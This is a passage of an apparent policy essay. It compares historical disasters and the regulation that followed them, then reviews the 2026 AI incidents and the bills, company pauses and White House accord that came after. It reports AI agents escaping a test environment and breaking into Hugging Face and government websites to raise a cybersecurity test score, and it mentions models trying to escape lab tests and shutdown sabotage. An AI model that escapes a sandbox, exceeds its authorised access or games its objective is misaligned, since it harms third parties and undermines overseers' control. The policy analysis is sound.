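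The culprit's location matters because a government can regulate its own companies but has to negotiate with another country. Domestic companies or agencies were at fault in four of the seven successes: TWA 514, Three Mile Island, the *Exxon Valdez* and Fukushima. Foreigners carried out the September 2001 attacks, but the aviation law worked by regulating American airports and aircraft. Responding to COVID-19 was harder because China had reason to resist an inquiry that might blame it.

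Distrust can help or hinder a strong response, depending on whom people distrust. After the *Exxon Valdez* and Fukushima, it made the companies' objections less persuasive. After COVID-19, many Americans distrusted the health officials who would have had to enforce new rules, and many states limited those officials' powers. Distrust is not necessary either, since the aviation law passed while trust in the federal government was unusually high.

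A slow event can prompt a strong response, as ozone depletion did, and some sudden ones, such as the false nuclear alarms, do not. Sometimes the harm is slow but the public learns of it suddenly. AI Impacts lists the Tuskegee study, in which government researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades to study its effects. The press exposed the study in 1972, and two years later Congress passed the National Research Act, which led to ethics boards at institutions that receive federal research money.

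### Expert bodies, industries and borders

Responses tended to be stronger when somebody already had the authority to force the relevant people to change. The NRC could order changes at power plants and the NIH could withhold grants, whereas neither the IAEA nor WHO can compel a government. Six of the seven successes were national. The exception is the Montreal Protocol, whose members made up for lacking this authority by restricting trade with countries that did not join. Having an expert body cannot explain why some responses were stronger, because almost every event in the table had one. The IAEA existed during all three nuclear accidents, but only Chernobyl led to treaties.

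Industry support is an imperfect predictor of a strong response. Airlines and pilots cooperated with the reporting system, utilities founded INPO, and DuPont backed limits on CFCs. But Congress passed the 1962 drug law despite the industry's opposition, and Japan imposed enormous costs on its utilities. Support can also result from the event itself. American utilities, for example, would probably have refused inspection by INPO the day before the Three Mile Island accident.

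Harm that crosses borders gives other governments a reason to act, which helps explain why Chernobyl led to treaties and Three Mile Island did not. But influenza and COVID-19 spread worldwide, and neither has led to a strong international agreement. National rules can also follow disasters that harm only one country.

### Getting a response, aiming it and keeping it

*Policy Shock*, a book comparing oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crises, describes responses ranging from cosmetic measures that hide inaction to stricter standards. Wiener (2014), one of its editors, answered "sometimes" when asked whether crises spur regulatory change. The features that bring a response differ from those that make it well targeted or lasting, so the question is easier to answer in parts.

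Large, visible harm seems to be the best predictor of whether there is any response. COVID-19 led to huge relief spending within weeks, and the crash of TWA Flight 800 led to funding for bomb detection even though a bomb had not caused it.

Rules are more likely to address the right danger when an investigation comes first. The NRC's requirements after Three Mile Island addressed the failures that the Kemeny Commission had found. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act in six weeks, and it included search powers that investigators went on to use mostly in drug cases. Adopting an existing proposal can make this problem worse, because it was designed for an earlier purpose, as Kefauver's drug bill was. But Congress wrote the aviation law almost as quickly as the PATRIOT Act, and it addressed most of the weaknesses the hijackers had used.

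Whether a reform lasts depends largely on who benefits from it afterwards. In *Reforms at Risk*, Patashnik followed American reforms of taxes, farm subsidies, airline regulation and other fields after they passed. He argues that the lasting ones broke up the old arrangement of interests and changed the politics of the field. The TSA fits this pattern, because the airlines no longer ran the checkpoints and did not want them back. Double hulls probably fit too, since an owner who has paid for a double-hulled tanker does not want to compete with cheaper single-hulled ones. The pandemic office that Congress created in 2022 had a statute but no comparable group to defend it.

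The same crisis can lead to reforms of different strength. James (2022), in *Ideas, Learning, and Reputation*, found that the strictness of American financial regulation in the decade after the 2008 crisis varied over time and between banks and asset managers. He attributes this to regulators' ideas about what regulation is for and to their concern for their reputations. Coffee (2019), in *The Regulatory Sine Curve*, considers the later retreat from the post-crisis rules predictable. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold for automatic stricter supervision of banks from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, collapsed in 2023, though poor management and slow supervisors also contributed.

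### Earlier lists of conditions

The Option Space proposes five conditions under which a warning shot is likely to bring an international agreement: an established institution, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political incentives to cooperate, and an available solution. Chernobyl met all five. After Fukushima, governments had an institution and a draft, but the United States and Russia had no incentive to accept expensive changes. The incentive condition is hard to test because any government that signs an agreement must have had some reason to.

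An established institution is also less necessary than the list implies. The Option Space mentions that the Mine Ban Treaty took 14 months to negotiate. The governments behind it had left the usual United Nations forum because talks there had stalled. The Option Space acknowledges that its conditions overlap and calls them a rough map rather than a predictive model.

Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry cyberattack and COVID-19: responses to crises work best when they can use existing institutions, expertise and monitoring. Its main example of success is the response to the financial crisis, when governments agreed on new capital rules that require the banks whose failure would do the most damage to hold extra capital. Chatham House attributes this success to harm that struck all the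 major economies alike, existing institutions, a shared understanding of the cause, and authority concentrated among a few decision-makers.

Two of these conditions look doubtful for the 2008 financial crisis. The harm was uneven, since no major bank failed in Canada or Australia. Americans also disagreed about the cause. Congress set up a commission to investigate it but passed its main reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, six months before the commission reported, and the members then split along party lines. *Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) found no significant effect of financial crises on economic liberalisation in democracies. That result is a reason not to generalise from 2008, although liberalisation is not a safety rule.

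The second case, WannaCry, was an attack in May 2017 that locked computers and demanded payment. Within a day it had infected more than 200,000 machines in 100 countries, and it cost Britain's National Health Service £92 million. Britain then centralised its response to such attacks, but few international rules followed. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of an institution with the authority to make them. It seems just as likely that the urgency passed because a researcher stopped the spread the evening the attack began by buying a domain name.

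Chatham House counts COVID-19 as the failure and blames the pandemic's contested origin, politicised expertise and a weakened WHO. This agrees with the table. But the pandemic harmed every major power, and far more evenly than Chernobyl did, so shared harm cannot be enough to produce a strong response.

The paper recommends drafting agreements before a crisis, and Chatham House gives the Kigali Amendment on HFCs as an example. A full draft existed years before governments agreed to the amendment in 2016. Having the draft ready helped them finish quickly once they wanted a deal, but it was not the reason they wanted one.

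The AI Impacts list is better evidence about whether a response addresses the danger that prompted it. It scores a dozen warning signs by how relevant they were to the danger activists cared about, how much harm they did and what policy followed. Mad cow disease scores low on relevance to genetically modified crops, because it spread through cattle feed and had nothing to do with genetic engineering. Yet opposition to the crops rose sharply in many European countries, and the European Union stopped approving them. AI Impacts says this moratorium persists, although the EU resumed some approvals in 2004. It also names the cloning of Dolly the sheep as a cause of the same change, so the list doesn't show how much each event contributed. British ministers had assured people that beef was safe, and the resulting distrust probably spread to other food.

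### How far thirteen cases can go

Thirteen cases are too few to rank nine predictors. Nine yes-or-no predictors have 512 possible combinations, and the table contains at most thirteen of them. A predictor could also look convincing by chance. If each predictor were a coin flip, it would have a 4.6 per cent chance of matching the outcome in at least ten of the thirteen cases, and the chance that at least one of the nine would do so would be about 35 per cent.

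The predictors also tend to occur together. In a typical American accident, the responsible party is domestic, a regulator with legal powers already exists, and little harm crosses a border. TWA 514, Three Mile Island and the *Exxon Valdez* all had these features and all led to strong responses, so we can't tell from them which feature mattered.

Well-documented events are overrepresented, and choosing another response to the same event would change some of the table's scores. Fukushima would be a failure if the table scored the IAEA's action plan, and the September 2001 attacks would score much lower on aim if the table scored the invasion of Iraq. Hindsight also affects the scores, because once a law has passed, scorers are tempted to call an old bill a ready remedy and to describe a compromise as support from industry. Researchers could reduce this problem by using scorers who do not know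 the outcome and giving them only documents written before it.

The cases are also not independent, because some later successes depended on earlier ones. The 1937 poisonings led to the FDA safety power that Frances Kelsey used against thalidomide, and the response to Three Mile Island became the model that reactor operators worldwide copied after Chernobyl. Counting each success as separate evidence therefore makes the pattern look firmer than it is.

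## AI incidents since 2023 and the policy that followed

The AI incidents of 2026 are a fourteenth case, although the response is still developing as of early December. The incidents did little damage. Companies have paused some work and members of Congress have written many bills, but Congress has not passed a safety law for the most advanced models.

Before 2026, governments acted on AI mostly because of warnings and forecasts. OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, thousands of people, including prominent AI researchers, signed an open letter asking companies to stop training more powerful models for six months, but no major company did. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the government. Days later, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration at Bletchley Park in England that recognised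 the potential for catastrophic harm but required nothing specific. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a strict safety bill in 2024 and a year later signed a milder one, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents, which carry out tasks on computers by themselves, could attack other systems. The agents got out of their isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and on 21 July OpenAI said its models were responsible. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 agents had joined the attack.

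The agents reached some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*. Hugging Face found no changes to its public models. The public was apparently unharmed, so the breach was a near-miss.

OpenAI had asked the models to score as well as possible on a cybersecurity test, and they attacked Hugging Face to raise their scores. Common Dreams quotes Theo Bearman, a former British AI policy official, who called the breach "a quintessential warning shot" and wanted regulation to cover models that companies use internally. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group, objected to words like "rogue". She thought people were mistaking a badly specified goal for autonomy, and that few of them understood the limits of test environments.

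This disagreement is narrower than the one over the origin of COVID-19, because OpenAI has admitted that its models attacked Hugging Face and has said what they were trying to do. If Khlaaf is right, the remedy is better engineering. But companies under pressure to release models may neglect it unless forced, so her explanation is compatible with Bearman's call for regulation.

Later disclosures made it harder to blame one careless company. Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, reported a fourth case in September in which one of its Claude models had reached outside systems during a test. Google and Meta disclosed incidents too. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that OpenAI's agents had also broken into or probed American and Australian government websites. The Australian sites reportedly included a portal for Medicare, the public health insurance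 scheme. None of these incidents is publicly known to have injured anyone.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Type |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | The US Commerce Department restricts access to two Anthropic models | Binding order |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role in the Hugging Face breach | Incident |
| 23 July | Two House members introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | Federal bill |
| August | OpenAI pauses some of its training | Company measure |
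| 9 September | California announces two laws on AI evaluators and auditors | State law |
| 12 September | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators | Company measure |
| 16 September | A senator blocks a kill-switch bill | Federal bill |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models | Company measure |
| 29 September | Six companies sign an accord at the White House | Voluntary agreement |
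| 29 September | A senator blocks another AI safety bill | Federal bill |
| 3 November | Democrats win both houses of Congress | Election |
| 30 November | Anthropic announces a waiting period and a training delay | Company measure |

### What the companies did

OpenAI made the biggest sacrifices. In August, it paused some of its most advanced training and moved resources to safety (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). It announced another pause on 25 September, and three days later said it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. OpenAI says the September pause put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The timing suggests that the incidents caused these decisions, and OpenAI had little commercial reason to hold back a finished model.

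But according to a *New York Times* report of 29 September, cited by Lau and colleagues, employees had told OpenAI's executives that the company supervised its tests poorly, and the executives dismissed their warnings to avoid delaying releases. If the report is right, the warnings were much like the memos about Davis-Besse that went unanswered before the Three Mile Island accident.

In early September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and publicly accused both Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He also committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Elon Musk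 of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind praised the essay but made no such promise.

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators. They could notice problems that a company would rather not report, much as inspectors from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) do at nuclear plants. But an American reactor operator outside INPO would struggle to get insurance, while an AI company that sends its evaluators away faces no comparable penalty.

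On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a law that would require audits and embedded evaluators and would limit how fast companies can use AI to improve AI. In the meantime, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on more capable ones. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) points out in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Amodei's proposed law would require a much longer wait, of 60 to 90 days.

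The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks 14 days is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that once AI starts to improve itself, six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level. Waiting 14 days for each generation would add only 84 days in total. The proposed legal limit would add 12 to 18 months, which would be more useful if safety researchers used the time well.

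Outsiders also cannot check whether Anthropic keeps its promise. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside the company saw the original training date, and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work and is therefore exempt from the wait. The post still argues that Anthropic delayed something, since the company mentioned a delay in its October filing for a stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk.

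OpenAI published proposals on the same day as Amodei's second essay. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI wants limits on how far AI can surpass people, and proof of adequate safeguards before companies pass each new capability threshold. It argues that shared standards would protect cautious companies from losing ground to others. That concern is reasonable. The next day, according to Phillips (2026) in *Call Me A Radical*, Amazon announced Ergo, a large model that anyone can download and modify.

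Companies that slow down together may also face lawsuits. Four subscribers to AI services have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A law requiring the same delay of every company would largely remove this problem.

### The accord and the channel to China

Trump called warnings about AI safety a "hoax" in September, but on the 29th he signed an accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. The companies committed to internal controls, dedicated oversight teams and independent auditors, with an independent committee to review the auditors' findings. Trump described the accord as "morally binding", meaning that companies face no legal penalty for ignoring it.

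The accord asks for much of what a good law might require, and auditors could give it practical effect if they publish what they find. But the White House has been secretive about its other voluntary measures. In June, Trump signed an order allowing the government to assess the national security risks of advanced models before release, according to Eastern Eye's *After a rogue AI incident, US lawmakers want the power*. Officials described the resulting framework to a few companies in August but did not publish it. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that more than two dozen advocates from the left and right asked for the framework's release.

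The United States and China also agreed in September to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Like the hotline that followed the Cuban missile crisis, it depends on both governments choosing to use it. The channel would do little to prevent an AI agent from one country from attacking systems in the other, but it could help officials establish quickly that nobody had ordered the attack.

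### Powers and laws that came before the breach

The most forceful American action of the year came before the breach, on 12 June, when the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 30 June. This was a clumsy use of a law written for another purpose, but it shows that the government can take a model out of use within days if it has the legal power.

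In September, California enacted SB 813, which requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess the risks of frontier models, and AB 1405, which requires the agency to register AI auditors. The deadlines are January 2028 and January 2029. Neither law requires a kill switch. Legislators introduced both bills in early 2025, more than a year before the breach, so the incidents may have helped them pass but did not inspire them. Illinois's AI law, SB 315, is even weaker evidence of a response, because the governor signed it before OpenAI disclosed the breach.

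A November report from Newsom's government is a clearer reaction. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*, an Arabic newspaper article, says the report recommends letting the state order a dangerous model shut down and keep the order in force while a company appeals. Developers would have 48 hours to report serious incidents, down from 15 days now. The report concedes that officials would struggle to stop a model already running on other people's servers, a problem that would apply to any downloadable model like Ergo. Newsom's elected successor, Xavier Becerra, says he will work with the legislature to turn the recommendations into law.

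Florida has gone after one company directly and is trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards.

The European Union's binding rules also predate the incidents. Its AI Act of 2024 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules, but legislators chose that date in 2024. Australia's government had decided in December 2025 to rely mainly on existing laws instead of passing a separate AI act, so it had few AI-specific rules to apply when OpenAI's agents reached its websites.

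### What the Kill Switch Act would cover

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The text on Lieu's website, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), carries a drafting date of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. The sponsors apparently acted as policy entrepreneurs, using the breach to advance a remedy they had already prepared.

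Rep. Ted Lieu's AI kill switch bill would require companies to keep the ability to slow or shut down their most powerful systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so in an emergency. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could have to pay $20 million a day.

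Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists several kinds of incident that would allow the department to act. They include unintended behaviour that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage, and cases in which a system sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitors or pursues a goal its developer never intended. The attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the last of these.

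But the bill might not cover that attack. It covers only incidents that happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the breach began in a structured test. (Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a system misbehave.) The bill also applies only to systems that a company offers to outsiders, and OpenAI had not released one of the models involved. Fox News and the Tom's Hardware article *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would probably not trigger the emergency power.

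Homeland Security could argue that the test ended when the agents entered another company's network, and OpenAI could reply that everything the agents did there was part of the test. Congress could settle this before passing the bill. Some exclusion for testing makes sense, because companies would test less if every dangerous behaviour they provoked counted as an emergency. Excluding only behaviour that stays inside the test environment would still avoid discouraging tests. Congress would also have to extend the bill to unreleased models.

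### Stalled bills in Congress

The FRONTIER Act, another bipartisan House bill, would cover unreleased models. Developers would have to report incidents, hire independent auditors and keep assessing the safety of their models. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A breach that did as little damage as the one at Hugging Face might not meet that standard, but the reporting and auditing rules would apply even without an emergency.

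The law firm Crowell & Moring dates the FRONTIER Act to June. But the House numbers its bills in order, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) comes after the Kill Switch Act of 23 July (H.R. 9917), so the June date probably refers to an earlier draft that the sponsors reworked. Either way, much of the bill's content predates the breach.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act disagree about whether it should override state laws. As introduced, the bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, audit and incident-reporting duties on developers. In November, its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes. A similar dispute over state liability laws blocked oil-spill legislation for fourteen years.

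The White House has also opposed state rules. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that in February officials told the Utah Senate's majority leader they were "categorically opposed" to a fellow Republican's AI safety bill. A state House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate.

In September, supporters of two bills in the US Senate tried to pass them by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted to require a kill switch in advanced models. *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (Anews, 2026) reported that Rand Paul, also a Republican, objected that the rule might burden ordinary uses such as medical software. Paul suggested a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a way to delay action. *Warner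 vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (Belmore, 2026) reported that Ted Cruz of Texas blocked a bill by the Democrat Mark Warner on 29 September. The Senate never voted on either bill, so the objections are little evidence of whether a majority would have passed them.

Cruz was negotiating a different safety bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. LaCasse reports that Coxon's resignation was the main reason for the talks, so one researcher's warning may have moved these senators more than the breach did. OpenAI was also lobbying Congress for mandatory national rules. But *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) quoted Cruz as saying that the two sides had no agreement and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the election.

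### The November elections

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. The question combined AI with data centres, the buildings full of computers that run it. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and many voters object to having them nearby. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them.

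Much of the political effort could therefore go into measures unrelated to the incidents. In September, the House voted 417 to 3 for a bill to protect consumers from the energy costs of data centres. Senate Democrats blocked it because companies would not have had to comply, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Even a strict version would not stop an AI agent from leaving its test environment. But other polling suggests a wider concern about AI. In an October survey, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of it.

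The new Congress meets in January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so a safety bill backed by every Democrat would still need four Republicans. Trump could then veto it, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of each house, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. National Law Review adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing and liability, and expects investigations to come before legislation.

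House Democratic committee leaders have asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. More than two dozen House members have formed a bipartisan AI safety caucus, which plans to assess the causes of future incidents. Lieu, a member of the incoming Democratic leadership, wants the current Congress to pass the Kill Switch Act before it ends on 3 January. As of late November, the bill was still in committee. On 2 December, Senator Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" and demanded a pause on advanced AI and a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

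### Scoring the response so far

The response is weak on enforcement. The pauses and the waiting period last as long as the companies choose, and nobody can penalise a company for breaking the White House accord. California's new laws are binding, but their deadlines are more than a year away, and they mainly regulate the people who evaluate AI companies. The European rules carry penalties, but those rules did not result from the incidents.

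The response is better targeted at what went wrong. OpenAI used its September pause for safety and security work. The breach began in company testing, which embedded evaluators and the accord's auditors could observe. The FRONTIER Act would cover internal use, but the Kill Switch Act would need changes to cover an event like the one that helped promote it.

The durability test does not apply until July 2036. It is also too early to count the absence of a federal law as a failure, because only four and a half months have passed since OpenAI's disclosure. Utilities took nine months to create INPO, and Congress took seventeen months after the *Exxon Valdez* spill to pass a law.

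## Whether an AI disaster would bring lasting safety rules

The AI incidents of 2026 did little damage, so we can infer little from them about what governments would do if an AI system killed many people. Those who expect such a disaster to bring lasting rules often point to Three Mile Island. Sceptics think people would disagree about what it meant, or rival companies and countries would keep racing anyway.

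### The optimistic reading of Three Mile Island

Optimists think Three Mile Island showed that the public can quickly turn against a technology few people understand. The resulting laws may be clumsy because legislators lack technical knowledge, but the industry may regulate itself well to protect its reputation. Optimists also stress the value of allies, because anti-nuclear campaigners succeeded in Germany, where the Green Party took up their cause, but failed in France, where they had no comparable ally.

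Public opinion did shift quickly, but only by about 15 percentage points, and the country was already divided over nuclear power. The optimists underestimate the law's effect, because the NRC's requirements fixed many of the specific failures in the accident. They also give the industry too much credit, because INPO needed the NRC's help to change the management at Peach Bottom. AI companies that regulated themselves today would have no regulator like the NRC to help them.

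### Why people might miss the warning

If an AI system that managed intensive-care equipment caused thousands of deaths, the news would probably emerge one hospital at a time. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and their lawyers would prefer whichever explanation protected them. By the time investigators found the real cause, much of the public would have accepted another explanation or lost interest. Some campaigners for a pause in AI development therefore argue that a disaster will help only if people already understand the danger.

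The historical record partly supports this argument, since events tended to change policy where an organised group was already pressing for change. But few voters knew much about tanker liability in 1989 or cockpit doors in 2001, and Congress still passed strong laws on both. Preparing officials and engineers may matter more than educating the public.

A related objection is that people have to interpret an event as a warning shot. A chatbot that threatens a user seems sinister to someone who already fears AI and looks like a silly bug to other people. Someone who promises to take the risk seriously after a warning shot, but treats every harmless incident as proof that the safeguards work, will never conclude that a warning shot has happened. Dillon and Tinsley's participants made much the same mistake. A partial solution is to decide beforehand which events would count. For example, a company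 could promise to stop training if a model escaped its test environment, even if the escape did no harm.

*Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book on the dangers of superintelligence, argues that clear warnings are unlikely. An AI system a tenth of the way to superintelligence would not destroy a tenth of the planet, so its misbehaviour might look unimpressive until it was too capable to stop. A disaster caused by a weaker system might also lead only to rules about weaker systems. In August 2025, the supplement described the response to earlier signs, such as models trying to escape in laboratory tests, as a "collective shrug". That description is out of date, since OpenAI paused training and held back a finished model in September 2026. But OpenAI did so only after its agents had broken into real organisations, which suggests that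 people do take laboratory warnings less seriously.

### A pandemic as a test case

Sceptics have also listed eight conditions for a warning shot to bring effective limits on AI. The table applies them to a pandemic started with AI's help.

| Condition | Would an AI-assisted pandemic meet it? |
|---|---|
| It is likely enough to happen | Uncertain: AI could help more people make pathogens, but companies try to prevent this |
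| It comes early enough for governments to act | Uncertain: a severe pandemic could absorb governments while AI development continued |
| People feel the harm | Yes |
| It is sudden | Mostly, though COVID-19 built up over weeks |
| It surprises people | Yes |
| People attribute it to AI | Probably not |
| It causes a backlash against AI development | Probably not |
| A response is available | Partly: this depends on preparation more than on the event |

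Attributing an outbreak to AI would require evidence that a person made the pathogen and that AI made a real difference. Scientists still disagree about whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory, and a pathogen's genes might contain no sign that its maker used AI. The AI company might keep only the conversations that its safeguards flagged, and those safeguards would already have failed to stop the culprit. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful culprit could divide the work among several accounts, or use a downloaded model, which would leave the developer with no record. Investigators might find the culprit's computer, but this can take years. The FBI took almost seven years to name the scientist it held responsible for the anthrax letters of 2001.

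Even if everyone blamed AI for the pandemic, they might not want less AI. Researchers would probably use it to develop vaccines and treatments, and companies could argue that the pandemic had shown the need for better models. People can also become angry at the remedy, as some did at vaccines after COVID-19.

These two failures would be serious for anyone who wants to halt AI development, but less serious for safety rules in general. Governments could require companies that make DNA to screen their orders, which would address the danger without hostility to AI. American grants for health emergencies rose steeply within months of the anthrax letters, long before the FBI named anyone.

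The list of conditions is also too strict. The Montreal Protocol came about without a sudden disaster, and the recombinant DNA guidelines without any harm. Long lists make success look unlikely, because an event with an 80 per cent chance of meeting each of eight independent conditions has only a 17 per cent chance of meeting them all.

### A race in which the size of the disaster doesn't matter

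Rivals might keep racing even if they all believed the warning. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The leader deploys first and the follower does not deploy. Their expected payoffs are:

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

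V is the value of AGI, and π is the probability that it is safe. D is the damage each side suffers if it is unsafe. I is the leader's investment, and S is the follower's share of the prize.

Suppose that AGI costs 10 to deploy and is worth 100 to the leader if it is safe, while the follower gets nothing. It has an 80 per cent chance of being safe, and each side would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. The leader's expected payoff is 80 − 200 − 10, a loss of 130, and the follower's is a loss of 200. Deploying first is therefore better by 70, although both sides lose. If the catastrophe were ten times as bad, the expected losses would be 1,930 and 2,000, and the difference would still be 70. The size of the catastrophe doesn't change the difference because both sides suffer the same damage, whoever causes it.

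In this example, each side would rather lead than follow if AGI were worth more than 12.5, but it could expect to gain only if AGI were worth more than 262.5. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region", and it widens as the potential damage grows. A nuclear standoff is different because a side that holds its fire can survive, so the prospect of a worse war gives it more reason to wait.

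Tan concludes that a warning shot would not slow the race if all it did was convince people that a catastrophe would be worse than they had thought. It could even speed the race up if each side trusted its own system more than its rival's. If each side thought its own system was 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, it would also see leading as a way to reduce the risk by 10 percentage points. If the warning shot then raised the expected damage from a catastrophe from 1,000 to 2,000, the value of that reduction would rise from 100 to 200.

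The result depends heavily on the assumption that someone is about to deploy. If both sides hold back, each gets zero, which is much better than losing 130. Tan reports that Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan replies that their model describes rivals before the race begins, when restraint is still an option. But even during a race, a scare that affects both sides could change what each expects the other to do.

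The damage also cancels out only if waiting does not make AGI safer. Suppose the rival needs another year, and safety research in that year raises the chance of success from 80 to 90 per cent. The follower's expected loss falls to 100, less than the 130 the leader would lose by deploying now. A larger catastrophe would then strengthen the case for waiting. Tan sees a similar effect when inspectors can confirm that a rival is far behind, but warns that a side may rush if it learns its rival is nearly finished.

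An accident might also teach people that safeguards fail more often than they had thought, rather than that a failure would do more harm. If the perceived chance of safety fell from 80 to 50 per cent, the advantage of leading in the example would fall from 70 to 40, which would help but would not stop the race.

### What liability or a treaty would change

A penalty that only the leader pays does not cancel out. In the example, a penalty of more than 350 if the system fails would remove the advantage of leading. Tan recommends twice the damage to each side, or 2,000, so that the leader considers both sides' losses. He admits that nobody could pay that much after a global catastrophe, but thinks a smaller penalty would still help. Because the courts might not survive to collect it, companies would deposit the money beforehand and forfeit it if they deployed AGI without a safety certificate.

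Legislators may be reluctant to impose such costs on an industry they want to encourage. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that the Price-Anderson Act limits American nuclear companies' liability for an accident to the amount of insurance available to the industry. A national penalty would also do little to restrain a foreign government.

A treaty could instead guarantee the follower a share of the prize. In the example, a share of about 44 per cent would remove the advantage of leading. But if AGI made one country as dominant as Tan assumes, nobody could force that country to share. A treaty would be easier to enforce if AGI gave the leader less power, but countries would then also have less reason to race.

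Such a treaty would also have to look fair to the country that was behind. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Several discuss the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. Governments seriously considered such radical ideas for a few years after the atomic bomb. But the Soviet Union rejected the plan, and one explanation is that it saw it as a way to preserve the American lead.

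### An AI version of INPO

Companies could also try to restrain each other without waiting for a treaty. In the Los Angeles Times, David Victor, a professor of public policy who sits on INPO's advisory board, proposes a similar institute for AI. He thinks industry experts are best at learning about new risks, and he treats that as a separate job from punishing companies that break rules. He would start with a few big firms working in the United States and expand later.

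Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters, similarly proposes in Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI companies evaluate each other's models before release and share safety information, with the state enforcing the arrangement in the background. He thinks one company's failure could discredit them all. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* also cites nuclear power and aviation as evidence that industry groups can improve safety.

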